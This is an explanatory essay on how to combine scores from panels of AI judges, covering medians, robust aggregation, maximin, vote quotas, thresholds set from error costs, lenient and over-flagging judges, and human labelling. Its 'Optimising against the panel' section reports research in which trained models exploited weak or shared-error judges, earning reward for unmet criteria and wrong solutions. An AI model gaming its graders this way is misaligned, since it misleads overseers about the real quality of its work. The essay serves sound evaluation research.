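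*On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (Hervé Moulin, 1980) identifies which combining rules never reward a false report. It assumes that each person has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. Among rules that treat everyone alike and never give a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction, the only ones that never reward a false report take the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers. With scores from 0 to 1, this rule is the minimum if the fixed numbers are all 0 and the maximum if they are all 1. The mean isn't one of these rules. An AI judge that scores alone may have no reason to exaggerate, but the median also limits the influence of judges that are extreme by accident.

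The choice between mean and median often matters. *DLawBench* (2026) tests AI lawyers that interview a simulated client and write a legal memo. Three AI judges check each memo and interview against a list of requirements, and the median of their scores is the final score. Using the mean instead would have changed just over half of the scores by more than 0.05 on two measures: whether the memo addressed the right issues and whether the lawyer asked the right questions. On the other measures, 26% to 31% of scores would have changed by more than 0.05.

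The largest possible change came when two judges gave a 1 and the third gave a 0, which makes the median 1 and the mean 0.67. *DLawBench* defends the median because no judge gave a verdict of 0.67. That is a good reason if each requirement is either met or not met, although 0.67 does show that one judge disagreed. The comparison measures how often the rules differ, not which one is more accurate.

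### RoPoLL and the price of robustness

Judges sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the item. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) scored thousands of answers with 13 open models and recorded zeros when its software couldn't read a judge's output. These zeros made up 0.6% of scores on one set of answers and 33% of the smallest model's scores on another.

If one judge out of N is wrong by D points, the mean moves by D/N, so a large enough error can make the mean badly wrong however many judges there are. RoPoLL, short for Robust Panel of LLM Judges, replaces the mean with the geometric median. If judges rate an answer on five criteria, each judge's ratings form a point in five dimensions, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points. The program starts with the mean as its estimate. It then weights each judge by one divided by the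 judge's distance from the estimate, takes the weighted mean as the new estimate, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops moving. Judges far from the others end up with little weight.

Acharya and colleagues also considered a trimmed mean, which discards the most distant scores before averaging, but it requires the operator to know roughly how many scores are faulty. Taking a separate median for each criterion doesn't require this estimate, but it can miss a judge whose ratings are plausible individually but very unlikely in combination.

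They then compared the rules by replacing some of the judges' scores with faulty ones. One test used a panel of three small models and 1,000 answers that humans had rated from 0 to 4 on five criteria. When 30% of the score sets were random mixtures of 0s and 4s, the typical error (root mean square) was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Mistral Large 3, a single model with about 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel, had an error of 1.55 under the same faults.

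The geometric median's advantage over the mean depended on the kind of fault. When the faulty scores were all zeros, or were the correct scores reversed, the two rules' errors stayed within about 0.3 points of each other. When the faulty scores were far outside the scale, the mean's error reached about 4,951, compared with 9.2 for the geometric median. Even an error of 9.2 makes the result useless on a scale from 0 to 4, and software that rejected impossible scores would have prevented both errors.

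Without added faults, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger than the mean's, with a median increase of 0.9%. The mean was also slightly better when Acharya and colleagues replaced scores with the correct score plus random noise, because averaging cancels unbiased noise efficiently. The difference can be larger for a single score. If three judges have independent, normally distributed errors, the median's error variance is about 35% larger than the mean's.

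An extra error of about 1% seems acceptable where judges often fail, but the experiments don't show how often RoPoLL would help with natural mistakes, since the researchers injected the faults themselves. RoPoLL also works only if most of the judges are sound. If two of three judges make the same mistake, the geometric median will be wrong too. If each judge gives only one score, as at the hospital, the geometric median is just the ordinary median, so leaflet B would still pass.

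### The minimum

The minimum applies the maximin principle, which ranks options by their worst outcome. Requiring the minimum to meet a threshold is the same as requiring every judge's score to meet it. Leaflet B gets 0.10, however high the other three judges' scores are.

John Rawls defended a version of maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a way to choose the basic rules of a society. He thought it suited unusual situations, such as those in which some outcomes are intolerable and the chooser has little idea how likely they are. A leaflet that could poison a patient may be such a case. But the minimum rule also rejects a leaflet that scores 0.69 for clarity and perfectly on everything else, which is not such a case.

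The minimum is also very sensitive to noise. Suppose a leaflet deserves 0.75 from all four judges, and each judge's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. About half the time, at least one score will fall below 0.70 and the minimum will reject the leaflet. The hospital's weighted mean rejects about 3% of such leaflets.

The minimum rule rejects a leaflet if any judge gives it a failing score, so larger panels tend to reject more sound leaflets. If each judge wrongly fails a sound leaflet 10% of the time, independently of the others, a panel of four rejects 34% of sound leaflets and a panel of nine rejects 61%. These figures are lower when judges share errors, because several false alarms then fall on the same leaflet. An operator who adds judges should still expect more false rejections unless the threshold also changes.

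### Between the minimum and the maximum

Ronald Yager introduced ordered weighted averages in 1988 to cover the ground between these extremes. The operator sorts the scores from highest to lowest and attaches weights to the positions instead of the judges. If b₁ is the highest score, b₂ the next, and so on, the rule is:

S = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + … + vₙbₙ

The position weights v are nonnegative and sum to 1. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, and putting it all on the first gives the maximum. Equal weights give the plain mean. With four judges, putting half the weight on each of the two middle positions gives the ordinary median.

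A cautious hospital might choose weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so that the lowest score counts most but doesn't decide the result alone. Leaflet A then gets 0.71 and leaflet B gets 0.56. Yager measured how close such a rule is to the maximum on a scale from 0 (the minimum) to 1 (the maximum). This rule is at 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the plain mean.

The family treats all the judges alike. A score of 0.10 has the same effect whether it comes from the safety judge or the clarity judge, so the hospital can't use these weights to make one concern count more. It can do that by using an ordinary weighted mean with a floor for the safety judge's score.

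### A faulty judge or a justified objection

The safety judge may have given leaflet B a 0.10 because it misread the leaflet, in which case the median gives the correct decision by disregarding that score. Or it may have noticed a missing warning that the other judges weren't looking for, and the leaflet should be rejected, as it is under the minimum. The four scores are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can approve B in the first case and reject it in the second.

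A rule that stops one wrong judge from changing the verdict also stops a lone judge who is right, a drawback that average error doesn't capture. If one judge can block an approval, a correct objection will count, but so will a mistaken one. A mean only softens this conflict by giving a lone judge some influence in both cases.

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation tool that can combine scores by mean, median, trimmed mean or weighted average. It also uses outlier detection to identify "rogue judges". Like the schemes that reward agreement, this could count against the hospital's safety judge when it correctly disagrees with the others. The tool also keeps each judge's reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a pharmacologist reads this reasoning when the judges strongly disagree, and can use it to tell an error from a valid objection.

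The hospital could also use different rules at different stages, taking the median of three models' patient safety scores and then combining it with the scores for the other concerns using a rule that is sensitive to low scores. Safety scores of 0.10, 0.75 and 0.80 would give 0.75, so one faulty judge could not block the leaflet. Scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80 would give 0.15, and the objection would stand. Using three models costs more than using one, and the method fails if two of them overlook the same danger.

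### Optimising against the panel

The rules are more likely to fail when someone produces items to please the panel. An author can revise a paper until AI reviewers score it highly, and developers train models on judges' scores. Under a weighted mean, the easiest way to raise the total is to target the judge whose weighted score rises most for a given effort. At the hospital, a gain in the clarity score adds twice as much to the total as an equal gain in the safety score.

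If the clarity judge also rewards a confident tone, the system writing the leaflet can gain points without improving it. The most lenient judge is the easiest to exploit this way, because it gives credit for improvements that aren't real. A judge that adds the same bonus to every leaflet creates no such opportunity, because changing the leaflet doesn't change the bonus. The median and the minimum make a single lenient judge less useful to the system, which must still satisfy judges with half the total weight under the median and all the judges under the minimum.

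Some evidence suggests that models learn to exploit weak judges during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with automated graders, describes an experiment with medical questions in which a model was trained against a weak judge. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited, the share the model didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65% over training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. The experiment used single judges, so it doesn't directly test whether a model would exploit the most lenient member of a panel.

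An author can also exploit an error that the judges share. Earlier research on reward models, which score answers during training, found that combining several often reduced this problem without removing it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern with a panel of language models. The model being trained got better at mathematics at first, but later its accuracy fell while the panel's reward kept rising. It had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. A median would probably not have helped, since most of the panel made the same mistake.

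Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much searching can inflate a score. Suppose a system produces K candidates and submits the one that the panel scores highest. If the panel's average error has variance v and no unusually heavy tails, the expected overstatement is at most about:

√(2v × ln K)

This leaves out any constant bonus that every candidate gets. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is 0.13 for 32 candidates and 0.19 for 1,000. Averaging reduces v only by cancelling errors that the judges don't share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared part.

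One test compared six ways to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems, using up to five judges. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems and a wrong answer for another 32 problems where a correct one was available. The minimum picked a correct answer for 13 problems, and the best single judge did so for 9. None of the rules was reliably better than the mean, but the test could have detected only large differences because the model that wrote the answers was so weak.

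Training a model on the average of a panel's scores can also work less well than training it with the panel's best judge alone. *EvoLM* (2026) tried several ways to combine five small judges during training, and the resulting models scored between 66.2% and 67.7%, compared with 69.3% when one judge was used. One of the five judges also graded the final models, so the comparison may not have been neutral. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used two judges to train a model to answer medical questions. The final score was 0.296 with one judge, 0.338 with the other, and 0.307 with their mean. When they excluded the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the score with the mean rose to 0.347.

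## Setting the threshold

With any combining rule, the operator has to decide how high the result must be for approval. The hospital's threshold of 0.70 and Cloudera's default of 70 to 75 out of 100 both resemble the pass mark of an exam. Decision theory offers a less arbitrary way to choose, which starts from how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that an item is acceptable, L_FA the loss from a false approval and L_FR the loss from a false rejection. If the operator approves the item, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_FA. If the operator rejects it, the expected loss is p × L_FR. Approving is at least as good when:

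(1 − p) × L_FA ≤ p × L_FR

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ L_FA / (L_FA + L_FR)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. If a false approval is nine times worse than a false rejection, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. At p = 0.85, for example, the expected loss is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 for approving and 0.85 for rejecting, so the operator should reject the item even though it is probably fine.

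By the same formula, a threshold of 0.70 is right when a false approval is about 2.3 times (7/3) as bad as a false rejection. That ratio seems far too low for a hospital, where a false approval might harm a patient and a false rejection means somebody spends an hour rewriting. If a false approval were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.99.

The formula also applies only to probabilities. Leaflet A's combined score of 0.72 is an average of four ratings, not a 72% chance that the leaflet is fit for patients. To find that chance, the hospital could ask its pharmacists and lawyers which of several hundred past drafts they would have released, then compare their answers with the scores. Suppose the hospital finds the following, with equal numbers of drafts in each row.

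| Combined score | Share of drafts fit for release |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 70% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 82% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 91% |
| 0.85 and above | 97% |

If a false approval is nine times worse than a false rejection, the hospital should approve drafts that score 0.80 or more. Leaflets A and B, at 0.72 and 0.78, would go back for revision. This works even though the four judges represent different concerns, because the pharmacists and lawyers already weigh those concerns against each other when they decide what they would release.

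The threshold should depend on the items that score closest to it. In the table, 90% of the drafts that score at least 0.75 are fit for release, but the good drafts at the top raise that figure. For drafts between 0.75 and 0.80, the expected loss is 0.18 × 9 = 1.62 for approving and 0.82 for rejecting, so a threshold of 0.75 is too low.

A round-number threshold can also fall where small changes have a large effect. *EVADE* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose and explain labels for pairs of sentences, then score the explanations. The paper varied the minimum score for keeping a label from 0.1 to 0.9 and compared the kept labels with those that people had validated. The share of validated labels that were kept fell as the threshold rose, and the drop became especially steep at around 0.7. *EVADE* used these results to choose its final threshold.

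### A fixed threshold and a growing panel

Adding judges changes the effect of a fixed threshold. Suppose a leaflet's true quality is 0.60, the threshold is 0.70, and each judge's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Judges | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that a 0.60 leaflet passes | Chance that a 0.80 leaflet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
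| 1 | 0.20 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 16% | 84% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 2% | 98% |

The larger panel is better for an operator who wants to approve everything above 0.70 and nothing below. But if an operator chose 0.70 by trial and error because it let through about the right number of leaflets with one judge, adding three more judges will change the number approved.

The best threshold can change with the number of judges too. Suppose the true quality of the hospital's drafts averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the hospital wants to approve every draft whose expected quality is at least 0.70. A low score from one noisy judge mostly reflects the judge's error, so the draft's expected quality stays close to the average. The right threshold would be 0.50 for one judge, 0.65 for four and 0.69 for sixteen.

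Adding judges has less effect when their errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries that used only Qwen3 models. If the errors in the leaflet example had a correlation of 0.95, sixteen judges would still pass the 0.60 leaflet 30% of the time.

### Who can block an approval

The threshold also decides which judges can stop an item on their own. A judge has the best chance of doing so when it gives a score of 0. If all the others give a 1, the combined score is 1 − wᵢ, which is below the threshold only if:

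wᵢ > 1 − t

At t = 0.70, a judge can always block a leaflet by giving it a 0 only if the judge's weight is above 0.30. The accuracy judge has a weight of 0.35, so it can. The clarity judge has exactly 0.30, so a leaflet with a 0 for clarity and perfect scores otherwise gets 0.70 and passes. The legal and safety judges have even less weight. The hospital would have to raise the threshold above 0.85 for a 0 from the safety judge, whose weight is 0.15, to always block a leaflet.

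The other three judges rarely give perfect scores, so the safety judge's score can sometimes change the decision. But even if the safety judge gives a 0, the leaflet passes whenever the weighted average of the other three scores is at least 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82.

Influence becomes harder to read off the weights when judges vote. Suppose each judge votes yes if its own score is at least 0.70, and the hospital approves a leaflet if the yes votes hold at least 0.70 of the weight. Four combinations of yes votes are enough:

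- all four judges (1.00)
- accuracy, clarity and legal compliance (0.85)
- accuracy, clarity and patient safety (0.80)
- accuracy, legal compliance and patient safety (0.70)

The clarity, legal compliance and safety judges have a combined weight of only 0.65, which is below the threshold, so approval requires a yes vote from the accuracy judge. It also requires yes votes from at least two of the other three. Clarity therefore has the same effect on the result as safety, even though it has twice the weight.

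John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed a way to measure this in 1965. For each winning combination, one counts the voters who could turn the result into a loss by switching to no. In the hospital's case, the accuracy judge can do so in all four combinations. Each of the other three judges can do so in two, because none of them is essential when all four vote yes. Of these ten cases, the accuracy judge accounts for 40% and each of the others for 20%.

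Banzhaf was criticising the board that governed Nassau County, New York. Its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58. A motion passed exactly when at least two of the three largest members voted for it, so the member with 21 votes could never change a result.

The power of the hospital's judges depends on the quota as well as on their weights.

| Quota | Accuracy (0.35) | Clarity (0.30) | Legal compliance (0.20) | Patient safety (0.15) |
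|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.50 | 42% | 25% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.70 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.71 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Raising the quota from 0.70 to 0.71 nearly doubles the clarity judge's power, because the accuracy, legal compliance and safety judges together no longer reach the quota. At 0.90 every judge has a veto, so the weights have no effect.

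These percentages assume that every combination of votes is equally likely, which is doubtful for AI judges. If each judge independently votes yes 90% of the time, the accuracy judge's vote is decisive for 97% of leaflets at a quota of 0.70, and each of the others is decisive for 16%. The accuracy judge then has about two thirds of the power instead of 40%. The Banzhaf index describes the voting rule. An operator can measure how often each judge changes a verdict in practice by counting the cases in past votes.

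### From a majority to unanimity

When judges have equal votes, the obvious quota is a simple majority, and a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952 seems to support it. The theorem shows that for two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. It always gives a result, which may be a tie. It treats all voters alike. It treats both options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. And if the vote is tied or approval is ahead, one voter moving towards approval makes approval win.

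Requiring three votes out of four breaks the condition in May's theorem that a rule treat approval and rejection alike. If the judges split two to two, the item fails, and it still fails if all four switch sides, so the rule favours rejection. A hospital probably wants this, because its two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad. May's theorem is a good argument for majority rule only where nobody has a reason to favour one verdict.

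How far yes votes must outnumber no votes depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time whether the leaflet is sound or flawed, the judges' errors are independent, and half of all leaflets are sound. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds that the leaflet is sound by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each no vote divides them by 4. If a false approval is nine times worse than a false rejection, the hospital needs odds of at least 9 to 1 to approve a leaflet.

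A lead of one vote gives odds of only 4 to 1, and a panel with an odd number of judges can't have a lead of two. So the yes votes must lead by three, which gives odds of 64 to 1. That takes three yes votes out of three, four out of five, six out of nine or 14 out of 25. The required share falls from 100% to 56% as the panel grows because the odds depend on the margin of votes, not the percentage.

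A fixed quota of 80% would be far too strict for the panel of 25. It would reject a leaflet with 19 yes votes and 6 no votes, although the odds in its favour would be 4¹³, or about 67 million to 1. That figure is not credible for real AI judges, which share many errors, so a large panel needs a wider margin than this calculation implies. Still, an operator who uses the same percentage for a large panel as for a small one changes how much evidence approval requires.

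### Judges that approve too much

The calculation also assumes that judges are equally good at recognising sound and flawed items. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference between the two abilities. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked the output of six of the models.

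Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so failing to catch it barely affected the judges' overall accuracy. On such data, a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approved everything, which would be right 92.5% of the time.

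For a judge like this, a no is much stronger evidence than a yes. A yes is 0.96/0.75 = 1.28 times as likely for a valid item as for an invalid one, while a no is 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 times as likely for an invalid item as for a valid one. If the errors are independent, it takes more than seven yes votes to offset one no. A majority vote discards most of this evidence because it gives yes and no votes equal weight.

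Take three such judges with independent errors and 1,000 items, of which 75 are invalid.

| Rule | Invalid items caught | Valid items rejected | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three must approve | 16% | 0.5% | 63 | 4 |
| Any judge can veto | 58% | 12% | 32 | 107 |

The majority rule catches fewer invalid items than a single judge would, because two judges have to notice the same fault. The veto avoids about 32 false approvals and adds about 102 false rejections, so it is the better rule if a false approval is more than 3.2 times as bad as a false rejection. For the hospital, a false approval is nine times as bad, so it should use the veto.

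Jain and colleagues proposed what they call a minority veto for their 14 judges, in which four votes against an item are enough to reject it. This rule accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It caught more of the invalid feedback than a majority vote did (30.9% compared with 19.2%), but still missed more than two thirds of it.

Shared blind spots probably explain much of this. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items, so no quota could have rejected them. If the judges' errors were independent, all 14 would miss only about 2% of the invalid items if each judge caught a quarter of them, and about 10% if each caught 15%.

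Jain and colleagues also chose the quota of four for a different purpose. They wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and a quota of four kept the largest error in those estimates lowest, at 2.8 percentage points. False approvals and false rejections offset each other in such an estimate. With their rates and 1,000 items, the panel would wrongly approve about 52 and wrongly reject about 42, so its estimate would be off by only one percentage point. These errors don't offset each other when a panel decides which items to release, so four may be the wrong quota for that use.

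They got better estimates by correcting for the judges' bias. If g is the true share of valid items, a judge approves this share:

approval rate = g × (share of valid items it accepts) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid items it accepts)

An operator who knows the two acceptance rates can solve for g. Jain and colleagues fitted the rates for all 14 judges together, using human labels for five models, and reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. An operator can use this method to estimate how many items are bad, but not to identify them.

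Missing verdicts matter more for a panel that approves items. In the experiment, about 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable. The minority veto counts only explicit objections, so a missing verdict has the same effect as a yes. That suited the experiment, in which most items were valid, but at the hospital a leaflet could pass because the safety judge had crashed.

Newer judges show the same leniency in some tasks. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four of them with the stricter of its clinicians on 50 medical answers. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. Claude Opus was too lenient 16 times and too strict 3 times, Gemini 12 and 3, and Grok 10 and 4. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had models look for faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. People considered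 5.5% of the pairs faulty. A panel of three model verdicts flagged only 1.7% of all pairs and found 11% of the faulty ones, while one human judge found 47%. The panel still agreed with the human majority on 95% of all pairs, because nearly all of them were fine.

But not every judge is lenient. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of 292 attempts to combine conflicting changes to a program. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepted none of the 111 attempts that people had found unacceptable, but it also rejected 64 of the 181 acceptable ones. If every judge on a panel were this strict, giving each one a veto would make little sense.

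### Judges that flag too much

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 AI judges that check answers from the company's tools after the fact, each looking for one kind of failure, such as factual errors or excessive praise. Analysts read the flagged answers and decide whether the product needs to change. Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 answers, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of those flags. On one day, an upgrade to a judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11%.

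When real failures are rare, even a fairly good judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and a judge flags every bad answer but also 8% of the good ones. It then raises about 80 false alarms for each real failure. If an answer counts as failed only when three independent runs all flag it, false alarms fall to about one for every two real failures.

For most kinds of failure, MagicSchool runs the same judge up to five times and puts an answer in the analysts' main queue only if the judge fails it every time. The software stops once the judge passes the answer, so most answers need little more than one run. The company also changed some of the judge models and rewrote instructions so that judges would fail only clear violations.

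On a test set of 2,482 artificial cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 (0.6% of all flags) to 43 (48.9%). The judges also caught all 570 invented failures that the team had designed to be severe and unmistakable. This is little evidence of how well they catch moderate failures, and some judges had only 12 cases in the set, so their true catch rate could be as low as 73.5%.

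Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the three changes, but their results suggest that unanimity was only part of the cause. Requiring more runs to agree can only remove flags, so the increase from 24 to 43 correct flags must have come from the new models or instructions. Five of the 21 judges still run only once, and one of them, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11.3% of the test cases to none. Repeated runs of one model also share many mistakes, so three runs would remove fewer false alarms than the calculation above implies.

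A second judge may add little if one judge is already good. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used Claude and GPT to find software tests so narrow that they reject correct programs. On one set, GPT alone caught 88% of the bad tests but wrongly flagged 17% of the good ones. When both judges had to agree to flag a test, they caught 81% and wrongly flagged 3%. Claude alone caught 83% and also wrongly flagged 3%, so adding GPT did not reduce false alarms.

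The Singapore veto and MagicSchool's rule adjust the same quota in opposite directions. Jain and colleagues made it easier for a minority of judges to reject an item because their judges approved too often, while MagicSchool made it harder because its judges objected too often. Neither rule is safer in general, so an operator has to find out whether the judges approve or object too often, how common bad items are, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

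MagicSchool itself uses a different rule when it checks students' messages for signs of self-harm as they type. According to Anthropic's *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*, the company alerts the teacher at once if either the AI judge or any other moderation tool flags a message. Missing a student in danger is much worse than interrupting a teacher, although too many false alarms would lead teachers to ignore the alerts. Rohlfs and colleagues say that their unanimity rule would be inappropriate for this kind of moderation.

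### How much human labelling a threshold needs

An operator can learn the judges' error rates only by comparing their verdicts with trusted labels, usually from people. Many do very little of this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) examined 49 studies and found that the median study used three experts to check its AI judges, and that 13 studies used none.

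Labels are sometimes hard to get. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) covers old programming languages such as COBOL, for which experts and human-labelled evaluation data are scarce. If an operator has only 25 flawed items to test a panel on and the panel catches all of them, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%.

The number of flawed items matters most when the operator is worried about false approvals. To be 95% confident that a panel approves fewer than 5% of flawed items, the operator needs to see it reject 59 flawed items in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If 7.5% of items are flawed, as in the Singapore data, the operator would have to label nearly 800 random items to find 59 flawed ones. Planting errors in sound items takes less work, but planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones.

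People also disagree with each other, so some items need labels from more than one person. Otherwise the operator can't tell whether a judge has made a mistake or has agreed with one of two experts who reasonably disagree. SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), a digest's summary of a September paper with the same title, reports that when the overlap between pairs of human labellers was only 5%, the decision whether to use a judge was wrong 25% of the time, and picking the best of ten judges failed 65% of the time. The summary recommends an overlap of about 25%, or more for judges close to the pass mark. Spreading the shared items across informative groups, instead of choosing them at random, can halve the number of good judges that an operator wrongly rejects.

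*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the labelled items at random within each condition that the operator wants to compare, and keeping them separate from the items used to tune the judge. Items used to set a threshold should be kept separate too. If the hospital tries twenty thresholds on 100 labelled leaflets and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes, that threshold's low error rate will be partly luck, so the hospital needs new leaflets to measure the real error rate. MagicSchool compared its settings and reported its results on the same 2,482 cases, so its figures may be somewhat optimistic.

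Similar items add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Ni, 2026) studies judges that evaluate AI agents and leave uncertain cases to people. The operator sets a limit on the error rate among the cases that the judge decides, then uses labelled data to find how many cases it can decide within that limit. But many agents attempt the same tasks, so a judge that misunderstands one task may misjudge every attempt at it. A standard calculation that ignored this could let the judge decide 98% of cases, but the judge's error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of simulated samples of tasks. When the method sampled whole tasks and the limit was 10%, a small trained judge could take over 30% to 59% of the work. The hospital would have the same problem if its 800 labelled leaflets covered only 40 drugs.

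## How a passing average can hide a serious objection

Even a well-chosen threshold applies only to the combined score, which can be the same for two very different leaflets. With a threshold of 0.70 on the weighted mean, the hospital approves leaflet B, which the patient-safety judge scored 0.10, and rejects leaflet C, which every judge scored 0.68.

### Leaflets A, B and C

All four judges scored Leaflet A between 0.70 and 0.75, so its average of 0.72 is close to each score. Leaflet B's average of 0.78 is close to only one judge's score, the 0.80 for legal compliance.

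No score from the safety judge could have stopped leaflet B, because the other three judges' scores alone bring its total to 0.7625.

Equal weights would reject B, but only by luck. B's average would be 0.69, which is 0.01 too low to pass but still higher than C's. If the writing system then improved the prose enough to raise the clarity score from 0.90 to 0.95, B would reach 0.70 and pass with the same safety problem.

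B's approval is also more stable than C's rejection. If each judge's score varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the scores in the example are typical, the weighted mean has a standard deviation of 0.026. C would then pass in about 22% of reruns, while B would fail in fewer than 1 in 500. An operator who ran the panel twice to check it would find B's verdict very reliable.

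Rejecting C isn't obviously a mistake, though. If 0.70 is the standard a leaflet should meet on every concern, C falls short on all four. In a weighted vote where a score of 0.70 or above counts as a yes, C would get none of the weight and B would get 85%. And if the hospital had calibrated the safety scores so that 0.68 meant a 68% chance of being safe, C would be alarming too. C is the better leaflet only if 0.68 means slightly below the hospital's usual standard and 0.10 means the leaflet could injure someone.

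### How far apart the scores can be

Leaflet B isn't even an extreme case. Suppose that all the scores lie between 0 and 1 and have a weighted mean of m. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so sᵢ² ≤ sᵢ for every judge. The weighted variance of the scores is therefore:

Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − m)² = Σ wᵢsᵢ² − m² ≤ Σ wᵢsᵢ − m² = m(1 − m)

The variance reaches this limit when every score is 0 or 1. For a mean of 0.70, the limit is 0.21 (a standard deviation of 0.46), which occurs when judges with 30% of the weight give the item a 0 and the others give it a 1. At the hospital, this happens if the clarity judge gives a leaflet 0 and the other three give it 1. Leaflet B's scores have a variance of 0.084, about half the largest possible value for its mean.

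A similar argument shows how much of the panel can oppose an item that passes. Suppose that judges with a share q of the weight give a score of f or lower. No other score can exceed 1, so the mean is at most qf + (1 − q). For the item to pass at threshold t, this must be at least t, which means:

q ≤ (1 − t) / (1 − f)

| Threshold | Most weight that can score 0 | Most weight that can score 0.10 or lower | Most weight that can score 0.50 or lower |
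|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 11% | 20% |

At a threshold of 0.70, an item can pass even if judges with 60% of the weight score it 0.50 or lower. A higher threshold leaves less room for opposition, but it also rejects more items like C.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

If the hospital keeps only the verdict, its records for A and B are identical, and if it keeps only the average, B looks like the better leaflet. A pharmacist with time to check ten approved leaflets would have no reason to start with B. The hospital also couldn't work out later how different weights would have changed the verdicts, or whether leaflets with low safety scores caused more complaints.

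*Privacy Washing* (2026) used three AI judges to check whether companies' privacy policies contradict themselves, and it kept their separate votes. In one of its two collections, the panel confirmed 32 contradictions, but only 12 unanimously. The other 20 were two-to-one votes, and a list of verdicts alone would not show this split. Someone who wanted to accuse a company publicly would probably want to know whether the judges had disagreed.

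Totals can hide even more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) compared ways of deciding whether players' actions succeed in a simulated crisis exercise. Replacing a fixed rulebook with a panel of four AI judges changed 40 of 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 outcomes changed in one direction and 16 in the other. An operator who compared two panels by their approval rates could easily conclude that they were almost the same.

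Human labels have the same problem, which matters because operators use them to test AI judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual ratings behind three software-engineering benchmarks. In one, six volunteers rated 400 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to code changes) from 0 to 4. The median served as the correct answer, so a message that all six people rated 2 has the same label as one rated 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 and 4.

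Half of the messages had a gap of at least two points between their highest and lowest ratings for how well they explained the reason for a change. In the other two benchmarks, only 3% to 12% of items were contested. Part of that difference comes from the definitions, since He and colleagues counted a code summary as contested only if all three raters gave it different scores. Six raters are also more likely than three to include someone with an unusual opinion.

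Comparing an AI judge with pooled labels can also exaggerate its advantage over human raters, because a median of several ratings is steadier than one person's rating. On the contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the volunteers' agreement with each other was 0.40. When He and colleagues compared each volunteer with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead could be due to chance.

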